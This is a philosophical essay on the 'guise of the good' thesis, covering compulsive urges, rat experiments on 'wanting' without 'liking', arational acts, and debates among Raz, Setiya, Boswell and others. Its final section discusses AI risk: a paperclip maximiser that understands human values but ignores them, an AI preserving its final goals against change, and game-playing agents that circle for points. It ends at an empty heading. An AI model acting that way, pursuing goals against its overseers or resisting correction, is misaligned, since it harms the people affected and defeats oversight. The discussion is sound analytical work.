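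Someone in this position seems to have two desires. She has an urge to check, in which she sees no good, and she wants to be free of the discomfort it causes. When she gets out of bed for the ninth time, her desire for relief makes sense of what she does, so her action satisfies the thesis about intentional action. But the thesis about desires also applies to the urge, and her desire for relief does not show that she sees anything good in the urge itself.

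We could try to find out what she wants by offering her a pill that would relieve the tension without her checking the stove. Someone worried about fire might refuse it, because the gas could still be on. Someone who wanted only to feel better would accept. But a pill that removed the tension might remove the urge too. If she accepted it, that would show that she wanted to be rid of the urge, not that she had wanted to check the stove for the sake of relief.

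Friedrich's account of desire suggests a way to bring the urge itself under the guise of the good. As Lauria and Deonna explain, he thinks that wanting a cup of coffee involves a feeling of need, a sense that one must have it, and that to feel this is to represent having the coffee as good. The person lying awake feels that she must check the stove. But someone about to sneeze also feels that she must, and it would be strange to say that sneezing therefore seems good to her. The feeling that one has to do something may be only a feeling of pressure, so Friedrich needs to explain what makes it an evaluation.

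### Wanting without liking

Some addicts still crave a drug after they have stopped enjoying it, and long after withdrawal is over. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation that distinguishes "liking", the pleasure an animal takes in a reward, from "wanting", a brain process that makes the reward, or something associated with it, attract attention and pursuit. They call this attractiveness incentive salience. Berridge keeps the quotation marks because "wanting" in this sense need not involve any conscious wish or thought about a goal. It depends on a network of brain regions in which dopamine plays a large part. According to the theory, drugs can make this network oversensitive, so that the sight of a syringe sets off intense "wanting" although the drug gives no more pleasure than before.

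There is good evidence that "wanting" and "liking" can occur without each other. In research mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berridge and Robinson found that rats deprived of the dopamine-releasing reward system still seemed to take pleasure in tastes, so they had "liking" without much to drive "wanting". To find "wanting" without "liking", Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tried to make rats pursue an object that hurt them.

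The experimenters injected a virus into each rat's central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain that helps give things their motivational significance. The virus carried a gene that made neurons there respond to light, so the experimenters could excite them with a laser through an implanted optic fibre. Control rats received a virus without the working gene. The experimenters then put each rat in a chamber 38 centimetres square, with a rod wrapped in electrified wire sticking out of one wall. The rod took up less than 2% of the floor, so it was easy to avoid. Touching it gave a shock of between 0.2 and 0.5 milliamps. The laser came on whenever the rat was within 2 centimetres of the rod and went off when it moved away.

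The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far from it as they could. Many kicked bedding over it, as rats do to things that threaten them. The rats with the working gene kept going back. In 20-minute sessions on three days, they received an average of five, seven and then eight shocks. About two-thirds nibbled or chewed the rod, often getting shocked on the mouth.

This behaviour was more flexible than a tic. When the experimenters put an opaque barrier between the rats and the rod, all five stimulated rats they tested climbed over it, about five times each in a session. Stimulated rats also learned to poke their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod, and did so about three times as often as for a sound they knew from their home cage. This is rather like a radio man going out for batteries. But the attraction depended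 heavily on the stimulation. When the experimenters left the laser off on the fourth day, seven of eight stimulated rats reduced their touches by more than half.

### What the rats were after

The shocks seem to have contributed to the rats' attraction to the rod, rather than being something the rats merely put up with because they enjoyed the laser. When Warlow and colleagues let rats turn on the laser without any shock by touching a metal spout, only 4 of 19 rats from the shock-rod group did so often enough to suggest that they liked it. The laser also didn't attract rats to a dummy rod that looked almost the same but gave no shocks.

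Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and found a stronger effect. The attracted rats received about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than 2 for control rats, even though the experimenters ended a session once a rat had taken 20. Stimulating only the neurons with D1 dopamine receptors worked just as well as stimulating the whole region.

The 2025 results make the laser harder to dismiss as the attraction, because more than half of the rats in these groups also worked for the laser alone. The rats that did not work for it took slightly fewer shocks at the rod than those that did, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, one of the comparisons included only four rats that had shown no interest in the laser, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Better evidence against the laser as the attraction is that none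 of the rats sat next to the rod without touching it, which would have given them the laser without a shock.

The evidence counts against another possibility, that the stimulation dulled the pain. The rats still flinched when shocked, and they soon began to avoid the rod when the laser was off. Warlow and colleagues also found that the same stimulation made rats freeze for longer at a tone that warned of a shock they could not escape, an effect a painkiller should not have.

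Even so, the rats probably didn't want the pain. Warlow and colleagues noticed that they would sniff around the rod, and sometimes hold back a paw as if to avoid a shock, before their fascination brought them too near. The researchers caution that "wanting what hurts" may not be the same as "wanting to be hurt". So the rats are more like an addict drawn to something he knows will harm him than like Velleman's Satan, who is drawn to a thing because it is bad.

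Nobody knows how far the results apply to people. Nguyen and Berridge point out that no human addict has had this kind of stimulation, and they suggest only that the laser may do in minutes or days what happens gradually in vulnerable people. They also mention an experiment in which people who had said they would pay to avoid an electric shock sat alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except press a button that gave them one. Several pressed it, one of them 190 times. But these volunteers may have been curious or wanted a break from boredom, and either motive would have let them see some good in the shock.

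But if people can have intense "wanting" without any "liking", then we can want things that we neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy. This would refute the view that pleasure is the only good we pursue, but few defenders of the guise of the good hold that view. The appearance version requires only that the rod *seemed* good to the rats. Berridge and his colleagues say that incentive salience makes a thing attractive, and perhaps this is what it is for something to seem good to a rat. Or perhaps "attractive" means only that the rat notices the thing and goes toward it. Rats can't tell us which reading is right, so the appearance version needs support from elsewhere.

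### Evaluative impressions

Hawkins offers the most detailed account of how something can seem good to a person who thinks it bad. She limits it to what Thomas Nagel called *unmotivated* desires, such as the mother's urge, which come over us without our having reasons for them. Like other defenders of the appearance version, she compares such desires to perceptual illusions. Her example is a straight stick that looks bent in water. Drowning the baby could similarly seem good to the mother although she knows it isn't.

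But she thinks the comparison leaves a problem unsolved. Philosophers generally suppose that seeing a stick *as bent* requires the concept of being bent. If desire worked in the same way, Velleman's objection that children want things before they have the concept of goodness would still stand. Even in an adult like the mother, it is doubtful that a sudden urge involves the concept.

Hawkins finds a solution in José Luis Bermúdez's work on how babies perceive objects. In some experiments, babies look surprised when one solid object appears to pass through another. They seem to have expectations about how objects behave, but they can't yet reflect on whether those expectations are correct. Bermúdez concludes that babies have something simpler than the concept of a physical object. He thinks it helps them acquire the concept and continues to organise what they see afterwards.

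Hawkins suggests that feelings may have a similar structure. On the analysis she adopts, judging that a thing is good means judging that there is a reason to respond to it positively, for instance by pursuing or protecting it. A toddler can't make this judgment, but when she sees a glass of juice, reaching for it may feel right to her, as if it made sense. Hawkins calls this experience an evaluative impression. A desire is an evaluative impression of something one doesn't yet have or hasn't yet done.

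Hawkins uses this to explain how children learn the word "good". When a parent says that the juice is good, the child can connect the word with an experience she already has. When the parent later says that the broccoli is good, the child feels no pull toward it and begins to understand that there can be reasons she doesn't feel. Velleman thought that adults teach children about value by disciplining desires that contain no evaluation, but Hawkins thinks the teaching works only because the desires contain an evaluation from the start.

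Adults still have evaluative impressions, which sometimes conflict with what they think. For a moment, drowning the baby feels to the mother like the obvious thing to do. This horrifies her, and she never believes there is a real reason to do it. Hawkins gives a happier example from a children's book about a young badger called Frances, who likes to make her lunch "come out even". Frances takes a little of her sandwich, pickle, milk and chocolate bar in turn, so that she finishes them all together. This appeals to her, though she couldn't say what is worthwhile about it.

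Frances's ritual is about as useless as turning on radios, but Hawkins would treat the two cases differently. Hawkins agrees with Quinn that a person moved by a bare urge would find their own behaviour mechanical and alien, whereas the ritual makes sense to Frances. On this view, the radio man has no desire because he has no evaluative impression.

People with compulsions also describe their urges as alien, but they may mean different things by it. Frankfurt's addict disowns his craving because he disapproves of it, though the drug may still feel like the right thing to take. A compulsive hand-washer may mean that washing her hands again makes no sense to her, even while she is doing it. Hawkins's account fits the addict well, but it fits the hand-washer only if she has misdescribed her own experience.

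Hawkins could accept the hand-washer as an exception. She claims only that "all or most" unmotivated desires are evaluative, and takes no position on whims or on appetites such as thirst. She doesn't object if someone calls other states desires too. This position is sensible, but it gives up the claim the critics set out to refute, that *every* desire involves seeing some good.

### Evidence for the impression

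The appearance version still needs evidence, other than the urge itself, that the person has the impression. Such evidence is easy to get for visual illusions, because people who know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal can tell us that the lines look unequal. Such evidence is harder to find for an urge to check the stove.

Dennis Stampe argued that nobody can consistently claim to want something that doesn't seem good to her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, "does not seem good" means "is not wanted". This makes Stampe's claim true but trivial, because seeming good is then the same as being wanted. If seeming good is something other than being wanted, the claim is doubtful, because a patient who says that she wants to wash her hands again, and that nothing about washing them seems good, may be describing her condition accurately.

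Hawkins relies mainly on the difference between desires that make sense from the inside and urges that feel mechanical. If people can notice this difference, ordinary desires probably include something that mechanical urges lack, but that something need not be an appearance of goodness. A pregnant woman with a sudden craving for chalk may find it alien only because she has never had one before, and it might feel natural to her a month later. Hawkins says that evidence from how experiences feel is not enough, and that her theory needs more empirical and conceptual work.

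Testing whether the urge responds to information would not help. If an addict loses interest in a syringe on learning that it contains salt water, then presumably something about the drug attracted him. But if someone still feels driven to check a stove that she knows has no gas supply, checking may still seem good to her, because the appearance version predicts that some desires will persist despite what we know, as visual illusions do.

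We also can't tell from a desire's cause whether its object seems good to the person. An electrode in the visual part of the brain can make someone see flashes of light, and these are visual appearances even though there is nothing to see. A laser might likewise make something seem good. So a craving produced by a drug or a laser could still fit McCormack's view that a desire for something worthless comes from a defective exercise of our capacity to recognise value.

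A person's thoughts during the urge are more revealing. T. M. Scanlon suggests that when we want something, our attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to count in its favour. The mother may imagine the silence, and the addict may keep remembering his first high. Such thoughts are evidence that they see something good in what they want, whatever they think of it on reflection. Pleasure at getting it, and not just relief that the urge is over, would be further evidence.

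Some hand-washers may show neither sign. Suppose one of them thinks of nothing in favour of washing, takes no satisfaction in having washed, and says that it made no sense to her at the time. It would then be hard to maintain that washing seemed good to her. A defender of the guise of the good would do better to say that her urge is like the need to sneeze and isn't a desire. Unlike someone who needs to sneeze, she plans her day around washing, but her wish to be rid of the discomfort can explain that.

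To rule out this reply, a critic needs an example of someone who goes to trouble and expense to do something pointless but would feel no discomfort at leaving it undone. The radio man would be such a person if he went out for batteries without being uneasy about the silence. The rats at the shock rod may be the nearest real example, but the researchers did not measure whether the rats were distressed when separated from the rod, and rats cannot report how the rod seemed to them.

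## Acts done in anger, and reasons the agent thinks are no good

People in a rage do pointless things too, but they seldom complain, as some hand-washers do, that the urge makes no sense to them. In "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse describes a woman who hates another woman so much that she tears at a photograph of her and gouges out the eyes. She does this intentionally but doesn't think it will hurt the other woman or achieve anything else. Hursthouse calls such actions arational. The agent has no reason for the act, in the sense of a purpose that shows what she finds good about it, and nothing explains the act better than her emotion. Other examples are kicking a car that won't start and jumping for joy.

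*Explaining Emotional Outbursts* (Bloom 2010) sets Hursthouse's examples against Davidson's view that anyone who acts intentionally acts for a reason, which consists of a desire and a belief. The view easily explains why the cook adds sage to his stew, but it has trouble with the woman who scratches the photograph. If we say that she wants to scratch out her enemy's eyes, we must add that she thinks she can do this by scratching a picture, which she doesn't. If we say only that she wants to scratch the picture, we haven't explained what she sees in doing so. She might want to relieve her feelings, as some people hit a cushion to calm down, but a woman in a rage may have no such plan and may not want to calm down.

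If Hursthouse is right, the woman acts intentionally but not for a reason, so her case threatens the thesis about all intentional actions but not the thesis about acts done for reasons. Whether it also threatens the thesis about desires depends on how the act seems to her. She attacks the eyes rather than a corner of the picture, and a stranger's photograph would presumably not do. This suggests that something about the act appeals to her, perhaps that it is as near as she can get to hurting the woman pictured. If she also feels satisfaction as she does it, a defender of the appearance version has fairly good evidence that it seemed good to her. The judgment version is harder to defend, since she may sincerely deny, even at the time, that ruining a photograph has any merit.

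### Raz on loosened control

In *On the Guise of the Good*, Raz (2008) accepts that expressive actions, such as kicking the nearest object in anger, are exceptions to the thesis. He thinks the thesis can survive them because it describes fully intentional action, and an act can be more or less intentional. An angry person loosens her control over what she does. According to Raz, this explains why she can act without seeing any good in the act, and also makes the act less than fully intentional. He says something similar about a kleptomaniac who walks out of a supermarket with a tin of pickled gherkins, and about a woman who puts on a dress and takes it off again because a hypnotist has told her to.

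Raz also distinguishes independent from embedded intentions. A person can have an independent intention, such as to fly to New York next week, even while she is eating or asleep. An embedded intention exists only in the way someone carries out an act, as when she picks up a glass and sips from it while thinking about something else. His revised thesis covers only actions done with an independent intention, and he doubts whether expressive actions can have one.

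This reply is better than listing exceptions, because the same fact must explain both why the thesis doesn't apply and why the act is not fully intentional. It works well for someone who kicks a chair as she passes it, but angry people can also act patiently. Suppose the woman remembers that the photograph is in the attic, fetches a ladder, and looks for a pair of sharp scissors. She now has an independent intention, and she seems to control her actions as well as anyone does.

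Raz would have to say that this woman sees some good in her act, as he says of a man he calls Jamie. There has been a horrible accident outside Jamie's window. He can't help the injured and knows the sight will make him ill, but he goes to the window and looks. He could have resisted the urge, so Raz doesn't treat him as a case of loosened control. Raz thinks Jamie sees some value in ending the tension of wondering what is out there, and probably in a pleasure he would rather not admit to. The woman on the ladder may be looking forward to a similar pleasure.

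But Raz relies partly on Jamie's decision to look as evidence that Jamie believes there is some value in looking. He admits that the thesis itself is sometimes the main ground for crediting people with such beliefs, and he sees nothing wrong in this. If we know that someone believes his brother is a bachelor, we don't need separate evidence that he believes his brother is unmarried. This is fair if deciding to do something is connected with seeing good in it in the way that being a bachelor is connected with being unmarried, but Kieran Setiya argues that deciding and seeing good are not connected in that way.

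### Setiya's argument

Many philosophers who reject stronger versions of the guise of the good still think that anyone who acts for a reason takes it to be a good reason, or at least to count for something. A review of Tenenbaum's *Appearances of the Good* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* suggests that if any view in this area is orthodox, it is this one. Setiya attacks it in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007) and "Sympathy for the Devil" (2010). The principle he wants to refute, as quoted in Wright's *No Sympathy for the Devil* (2020), is that if someone does a thing on the ground that *p*, she believes that *p* is a normative reason for her to do it.

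His argument depends on the difference between a normative reason and a motivating reason, the consideration in light of which someone acts.

1. Someone who acts for a reason knows what she is doing and can say why.
2. To take a consideration as one's reason is to believe that one is acting because of it, where this belief also helps to move one to act.
3. Believing that a consideration explains one's act is not the same as believing that it justifies the act or counts in its favour.
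4. Acting for a reason requires the belief described in premise 2, but no belief about what counts in favour of the act.
5. Therefore a person can act for a reason that she thinks counts for nothing.

Setiya's example is a man who runs out of a burning house in his underwear. Asked why he is running, he says that the house is on fire. He knows what he is doing and why, as premise 1 requires. He believes that he is running because of the fire, and this belief helps keep him running, so he takes the fire as his reason in the sense of premise 2. The other person then points out that his family is trapped inside, and that the fire is a reason to go back for them rather than save himself. The man agrees that the fire is no reason for him to flee, but says that it is the reason for which he is fleeing. He doesn't contradict himself, because he is explaining his flight rather than defending it,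 which is the distinction in premise 3. If acting for a reason requires nothing more, as premise 4 says, then he is fleeing for a reason that he thinks does not count at all in favor of fleeing.

The example is weaker than the argument. The man wants to survive, and surviving is plainly good for him. When he says the danger is no reason to flee, he probably means it doesn't come close to justifying leaving his family behind. He can mean this and still see some good in getting out alive.

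Premise 3 is true, but it gives Setiya's argument little support. Raz's bachelor example shows that two beliefs can differ even though nobody who understands the words has the first without the second. Taking something as one's reason and taking it to count in favour of one's act could be connected in the same way. So the argument depends on premise 4.

*The Standards of Practical Reasoning* (Silverstein 2010) sets out a further argument Setiya gives in support of premise 4. It starts from Anscombe's observation that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. Setiya uses a simpler claim, that someone who acts intentionally must be doing something she believes she is doing. He thinks this could hardly be a coincidence and that a theory of action ought to explain it. The guise of the good doesn't explain it, since a woman can see that a walk would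 do her good without believing she is walking. Setiya's theory does, because on his account taking the fine weather as one's reason for walking already includes believing that one is walking.

This shows that the guise of the good is an incomplete theory of action, but not that it is false, because acting for a reason might involve both a belief about what one is doing and a view of what is good about it. Setiya would answer that once the belief about what one is doing has explained the act, we don't need the view of what is good about it.

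Silverstein doubts that an agent's belief that she is acting for a certain reason explains her act. Setiya calls this a "desire-like belief", meaning that it also leads her to act. Most beliefs about the causes of our own behaviour have no such power. A man may believe that he blushes because people are looking at him, but that belief doesn't make him blush. Silverstein complains that "desire-like" merely names the feature that needs explaining. The motivation is easier to explain if the belief is about what counts in favour of acting, because philosophers commonly hold that such beliefs motivate us. Silverstein nevertheless finds Setiya's examples of people who knowingly pursue something worthless or bad "entirely convincing", and he isn't defending the guise of the good. He prefers Velleman's theory, on which the belief engages a drive to understand our own behaviour.

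### Knowing why one acts

In his reply to Setiya, Raz imagines that Jill has killed Jim. We could explain this by saying that she was jealous of him, felt a sudden rage, or wanted to inherit his money. All three explanations may be true, and Jill may know it. Raz thinks only the third explains why she decided to kill Jim when she could have resisted the urge, because only it mentions something that made killing him seem worthwhile. Jealousy and rage could equally explain how she lost control and killed him by accident. He argues that Setiya's theory can't account for this difference, since it requires only that the agent can explain what she does.

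Setiya's theory can account for some of it. It requires that the agent's belief about why she is acting help to move her. Jill's rage moves her, but even if she knows that she is in a rage, that knowledge may play no part. By contrast, her belief that she is killing Jim for his money guides her, since it would lead her to check his will first. The case is harder for Setiya if Jill is angry because Jim humiliated her, knows that this is why she wants to kill him, and is spurred on by the thought. Setiya would say that the humiliation is her reason. Raz would agree only if she also thought that it made killing Jim worth doing, for instance as a way of getting even. This is the same disagreement they have about premise 4, so the case doesn't settle it.

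Amir Saemi, who defends the correctness version of the thesis, thinks Setiya makes a different mistake. On his view, Setiya assumes that the content of an agent's answer to the question "Why?" is enough to determine her motivating reason, when it also matters what the answer is based on. Suppose two employees both arrive late because their manager has treated them badly. One is protesting. The other blamed the traffic until his therapist persuaded him that he lingers at home out of resentment. Both can now give the same true answer, but the second man knows his answer only as an observer would, and the bad treatment doesn't seem to be *his* reason for being late.

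Setiya can deal with this example, because the therapist's explanation isn't what keeps the second man at home. He can also say that the protester needs no evidence about why she is late, since she decided to be late for that reason. Saemi's point then raises the question of how her decision gives her this knowledge. He thinks the guise of the good presupposes that beliefs about normative reasons help to provide it, so that the protester knows why she is late partly because she thinks the bad treatment justifies a protest. This is plausible in her case, but someone could know she had decided to be late without thinking anything justified it.

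Saemi suggests that the thesis is more likely to be true if it requires only a disposition to judge that one has a normative reason, and not an actual belief. This helps with people who act too quickly to form any opinion about their reasons. It doesn't obviously help with the man outside the burning house, who, when asked, judges that the danger is no reason to flee.

Wright also argues that anyone who acts on a consideration would have treated it as relevant if they had first deliberated about whether to act. She holds that deliberation consists in weighing considerations for and against, so they would have treated it as a normative consideration. This is probably true of most people. But Wright counts considerations against an act as normative too, and the man might have treated the fire as highly relevant because it was a reason to stay and help his family. So her argument doesn't show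 by itself that he would have seen the fire as counting in favour of running away, and it doesn't show what he actually thought as he ran.

Silverstein makes the more limited point that Setiya's account leaves open how a person deliberates, because on that account she takes something as her reason only when she is already acting. Perhaps people can deliberate only by asking what there is to be said for each option. If so, someone who deliberates and then does what she has decided on acts under the guise of the good, and Setiya's conclusion would hold mainly of people who act without thinking or against their own conclusions, as many do in anger.

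### Dave and the coffee drinker

Setiya also objects to the argument from intelligibility, which says that an action makes sense to the agent only if she sees some good in it. Raz wrote, "I cannot choose to have coffee because I love Sophocles." Setiya imagines someone who is told that a woman is drinking coffee because she loves Sophocles, and who protests that this makes no sense. Hearing that she thinks loving Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee doesn't help him. So seeing an act as good, or as supported by a reason, isn't enough to make it intelligible, and Setiya can then ask why seeing it that way should be necessary.

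Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, gives a real example of the same thing. A man called Dave was walking down a quiet street late one night when he saw a car coming. It occurred to him that he should kneel in the road and let it hit him. This "seemed to make perfect sense", and he knelt. The car stopped just in front of him, and the driver got out and demanded to know what he was doing. Dave said he didn't know, and about 25 years later he still didn't. He says he had never considered suicide before and doesn't remember even being sad that night. The story rests on one man's memory of a distant event, but there is no obvious reason to think he made it up.

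Dave thought that he should kneel, but kneeling still made no sense to him in the relevant sense, because he could see no point in it. Boswell concludes that an agent has to see some *specific* kind of good in what she does. If the coffee drinker thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, we may wonder where she got this idea, but we can see what she is after. Boswell draws a comparison with belief, where nobody can give "it is true" as her only reason for believing something. Every belief aims at truth, and a reason has to show in some particular way that this belief meets that aim. He thinks that "it is good" and "I ought to do it" are equally empty as reasons for acting.

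Boswell gives the same answer to Derek Baker, who imagines someone with a blind urge to turn a knob anticlockwise. Baker points out that the urge becomes no more intelligible if we add a feeling that there is a reason to turn the knob. Boswell agrees, but asks us to suppose instead that the person is locked in a dungeon and feels that turning the knob will set her free. That feeling makes sense of the act, even if she knows it is mistaken.

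Someone might object that a miser can see that giving his workers a bonus would be charitable and still find the idea quite foreign. He has a specific good in mind, but giving the bonus may not be intelligible to him. Boswell replies that the miser only agrees in the abstract that the bonus would be charitable, and doesn't appreciate its value in the way that matters for action. This may be right, but Boswell must then explain what it is to appreciate a value without defining it as whatever makes an act intelligible.

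Boswell's answer defends the argument from intelligibility well, but it makes the guise of the good harder to defend for those who, like Tenenbaum, keep goodness out of the content of a desire. Boswell argues that a specific good makes an act intelligible only if the agent has it in mind, and that defenders should therefore put the good into the content of the agent's attitudes. Tenenbaum could perhaps reply that the dungeon prisoner has freedom in mind, and that she takes freedom to be good by wanting it.

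Boswell's thesis covers only acts done for a reason, and Boswell thinks Dave had no reason of his own, so Dave doesn't refute it. A better test of Setiya's premise 4 is an example Boswell borrows from Philip Clark. A man is spray-painting his left shoe. He says he is doing it to make the shoe weigh a little more than the right one, and he has no further purpose. It isn't art or part of a game, and he can't see why anyone is puzzled. On Setiya's theory, the man acts for a reason as long as he believes that he is painting the shoe because of the extra weight, and this belief helps to move him. Boswell would say that the man has given no reason that makes sense of his act.

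The man with the shoe is a purer case than the man in the burning house, since there is no obvious good that he must have seen, but he is also much harder to believe in. Readers who find him merely eccentric will accept premise 4, while those who think he must be hiding something or has lost his mind will reject it.

### Reasons in place of the good

Gregory (2013), in *The Guise of Reasons*, thinks critics have found real counterexamples to the guise of the good, but that defenders can avoid them by replacing the good with normative reasons. On his proposal, we want to do only what we believe we have some normative reason to do. His first examples are people who act on principle. Jonathan Dancy imagines promising his children that he will tie his right shoelace first on alternate days if they do their homework without a fuss. He may think he ought to keep the promise and that there is nothing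 good about tying his laces in that order. A miner in one of Raz's examples votes against closing his pit, and says he has no hope of saving it, "just principles". Both men see a reason for what they do, even if they see no good in it.

Gregory treats anger and guilt in the same way. He describes Jeff, who has had an upsetting argument with his partner and now wants to destroy a difficult project he has worked on for much of his recent life. It is hard to name any good Jeff sees in this, but he may feel that it is fitting for the project to be destroyed, and so think he has a reason to destroy it. Watson's squash player may likewise believe for a moment that his opponent deserves to be hit in the face with a racquet.

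Raz would object that every reason for an act depends on some good in it. If an act saves someone's life and also protects a beautiful picture, there are two reasons to do it, and Raz thinks we count two because the act does two kinds of good. Gregory answers that even if every reason does depend on some good, people can have false beliefs about this. A person can think he has a duty to do something that is in no way good, even if he is wrong.

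Gregory's proposal also neatly explains why we can wish to do the impossible but can't want to do it. If a person can have a reason to do only what she is able to do, and wants to do only what she thinks she has a reason to do, she won't want to do what she thinks she can't. Velleman had used the same contrast between wishing and wanting as evidence against the guise of the good.

But replacing the good with reasons doesn't answer Setiya's argument, which is already directed at a principle about normative reasons. The man outside the burning house says that the danger is no reason for him to flee. If he is right about his own beliefs, he is a counterexample to Gregory's thesis as much as to the traditional one. Gregory says that Setiya's more theoretical objections are beyond the scope of his paper and may not apply to a thesis about desires. But he also holds that our intentions and actions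 come from our desires. If a desire moved the man to act for a reason he thought counted for nothing, that desire would be a problem for Gregory too.

Gregory's suggestion about how people talk does help. When someone says she has a reason to do something, her listeners assume that the reason is of some importance. The man might therefore believe that saving his own life gives him *some* reason to run, but deny that he has a reason because it would be grotesque to mention his own safety while his family burned. This plausibly explains what he says, but Gregory acknowledges that defenders of the guise of the good can use the same point, so it doesn't favour appealing to reasons over appealing to the good.

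Gregory's treatment of Jeff is open to his own objection to the traditional view. He says that the guise of the good becomes trivial if its defenders credit people with value judgments merely because they have desires. Yet his evidence that Jeff believes he has a reason is largely that Jeff wants to destroy the project. Better evidence would be that Jeff told himself he deserved to lose it, or felt afterwards that justice had been done. If Jeff thought nothing of the kind, he would be as much of a problem for the guise of reasons as for the guise of the good.

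### Williams's extra step

Bernard Williams doubted that we need such strange examples. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he considers a Kantian argument that rational agents must value their own freedom, because they need it to get the things they want and must think those things good. Williams denies that they must think those things good, saying that going from wanting something to thinking it good takes an "extra step". If a person calls a thing good, she implies, however vaguely, that other people could recognise it as good too. If she calls it good *for her*, she looks beyond what she wants at the moment to her longer-term interests. She can want the thing without doing either.

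Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, compares Williams's position with Setiya's view that we can explain actions without mentioning any evaluation. Unlike Setiya, Williams doesn't offer a rival theory of action. He also relies on ordinary wants, whereas most critics have looked for compulsive or perverse ones. Orsi thinks Williams's objections succeed against the available replies, and that a guise of reasons would face similar problems.

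The obvious reply to Williams is that he overlooks other kinds of good. A man who scratches an itch may think only that it feels good, without supposing that anyone else should agree or considering how his life is going. Orsi rejects a similar reply, which appeals to what is good for the agent here and now. He thinks philosophers invented this idea to save the thesis, and that Williams was asking about goodness as people ordinarily understand it. But people often say that things feel good, and they usually don't mean that those things serve their long-term interests. Raz says openly that the thesis uses a broader notion of the good than everyday speech does, but the broader the notion, the more a defender has to explain what it excludes.

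Orsi finds another argument in the same passage. Suppose someone puts all the value of her life into a single desire, to live a spiritual and celibate life, but still sometimes desires sex. If she sees some good in everything she desires, she puts some value into sex as well, so she can't have put all of it into the spiritual life. But there seem to be people like her.

Defenders of the appearance version can say that sex only *seems* good to the celibate woman, and that she doesn't value it because she doesn't judge it to be good. Orsi replies that she would then have a conflict between values, when she has only a conflict between desires. This reply isn't convincing. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but that person has no doubt about their length. Similarly, sex can seem good to the celibate woman without making her unsure what is worth having.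 Orsi grants that the argument is not conclusive, and claims only that it puts the burden of proof on those who think every desire involves an evaluation. They can meet this burden fairly well for the woman with the photograph, who takes care over the eyes and enjoys ruining them. It is harder to meet for someone who idly touches a dark spot on a wall, because such a brief desire leaves little evidence of how anything seemed.

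## An AI that understands human values without caring about them

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have long imagined a machine that can predict every moral judgment people would make but pursues something else. Asked whether it would be wrong to turn a town and everyone in it into paperclips, the machine answers yes, explains why, and then makes the paperclips. It seems to pursue what it knows to be bad, so it looks like another counterexample to the guise of the good. Writers on AI seldom discuss the guise of the good by name, and its defenders and critics have mostly written about people, so we have to work out how the two debates bear on each other.

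### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends. A machine could use this skill to make paperclips, count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system might be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent system that had a strong desire to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

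In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supports the idea with a story about aliens who offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. If we could do this planning for the money, a machine could presumably do it for the sake of the paperclips. But the story shows only that the planning is possible. We would be making paperclips to get money, which we see as good, so the story doesn't show whether any agent could want paperclips for their own sake.

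Bostrom notes that David Hume's theory of motivation would support this possibility. Hume thought that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If so, no amount of knowledge would by itself give a machine a goal. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate action, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. The guise of the good would not apply to such a machine, but the machine could still be dangerous.

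Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds some evidence for orthogonality in how engineers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, they choose a reward function, which scores what the system does, and training makes the system better at getting a high score. The same methods work for a great variety of reward functions, including pointless ones. Some systems trained on video games learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game, and they did this very competently. Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether engineers could train a superintelligence's much broader abilities with just any reward function. If they couldn't, its abilities would put some limits on its goals.

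Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving without justification from the claim that an intelligent machine could have hostile goals to the claim that it probably would. Bostrom's arguments support only the weaker claim, so people who fear such a machine also need arguments about how engineers are likely to build it.

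### The genie that knows

"The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, describes a superintelligent machine that understands what people mean by their wishes but does not have the goal of giving it to them. The machine ruins their lives when it grants their wishes, although it is neither stupid nor malicious. Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about advanced AI, was answering the common objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know what its makers meant.

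In a passage quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Bensinger says that programmers have to write goals into an early version of an AI, when they don't fully understand human values themselves. Their mistakes will go on shaping what it does "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". The AI could then rewrite its goals, but it would need a reason to. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason *not* to change its final goals, because it would then be less likely to achieve the original ones.

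Barnett also quotes a comparison from MIRI's 2017 research agenda. People know that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the purpose of reproduction, but knowing this doesn't make them find contraception abhorrent. They see good in sex but no particular good in having as many descendants as possible. So people can understand the process that made them without adopting its "aim", and this is consistent with the guise of the good.

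Dung points out that, under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence can be the best in the world at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers and still have no motive to do what the papers recommend. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on the decisions of robots in science fiction, reports that a language model understood the ethics and the human intentions involved in the paperclip scenario. It takes this as a challenge to the thesis, but that confuses knowledge about goals with having them.

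### Language models and the question of caring

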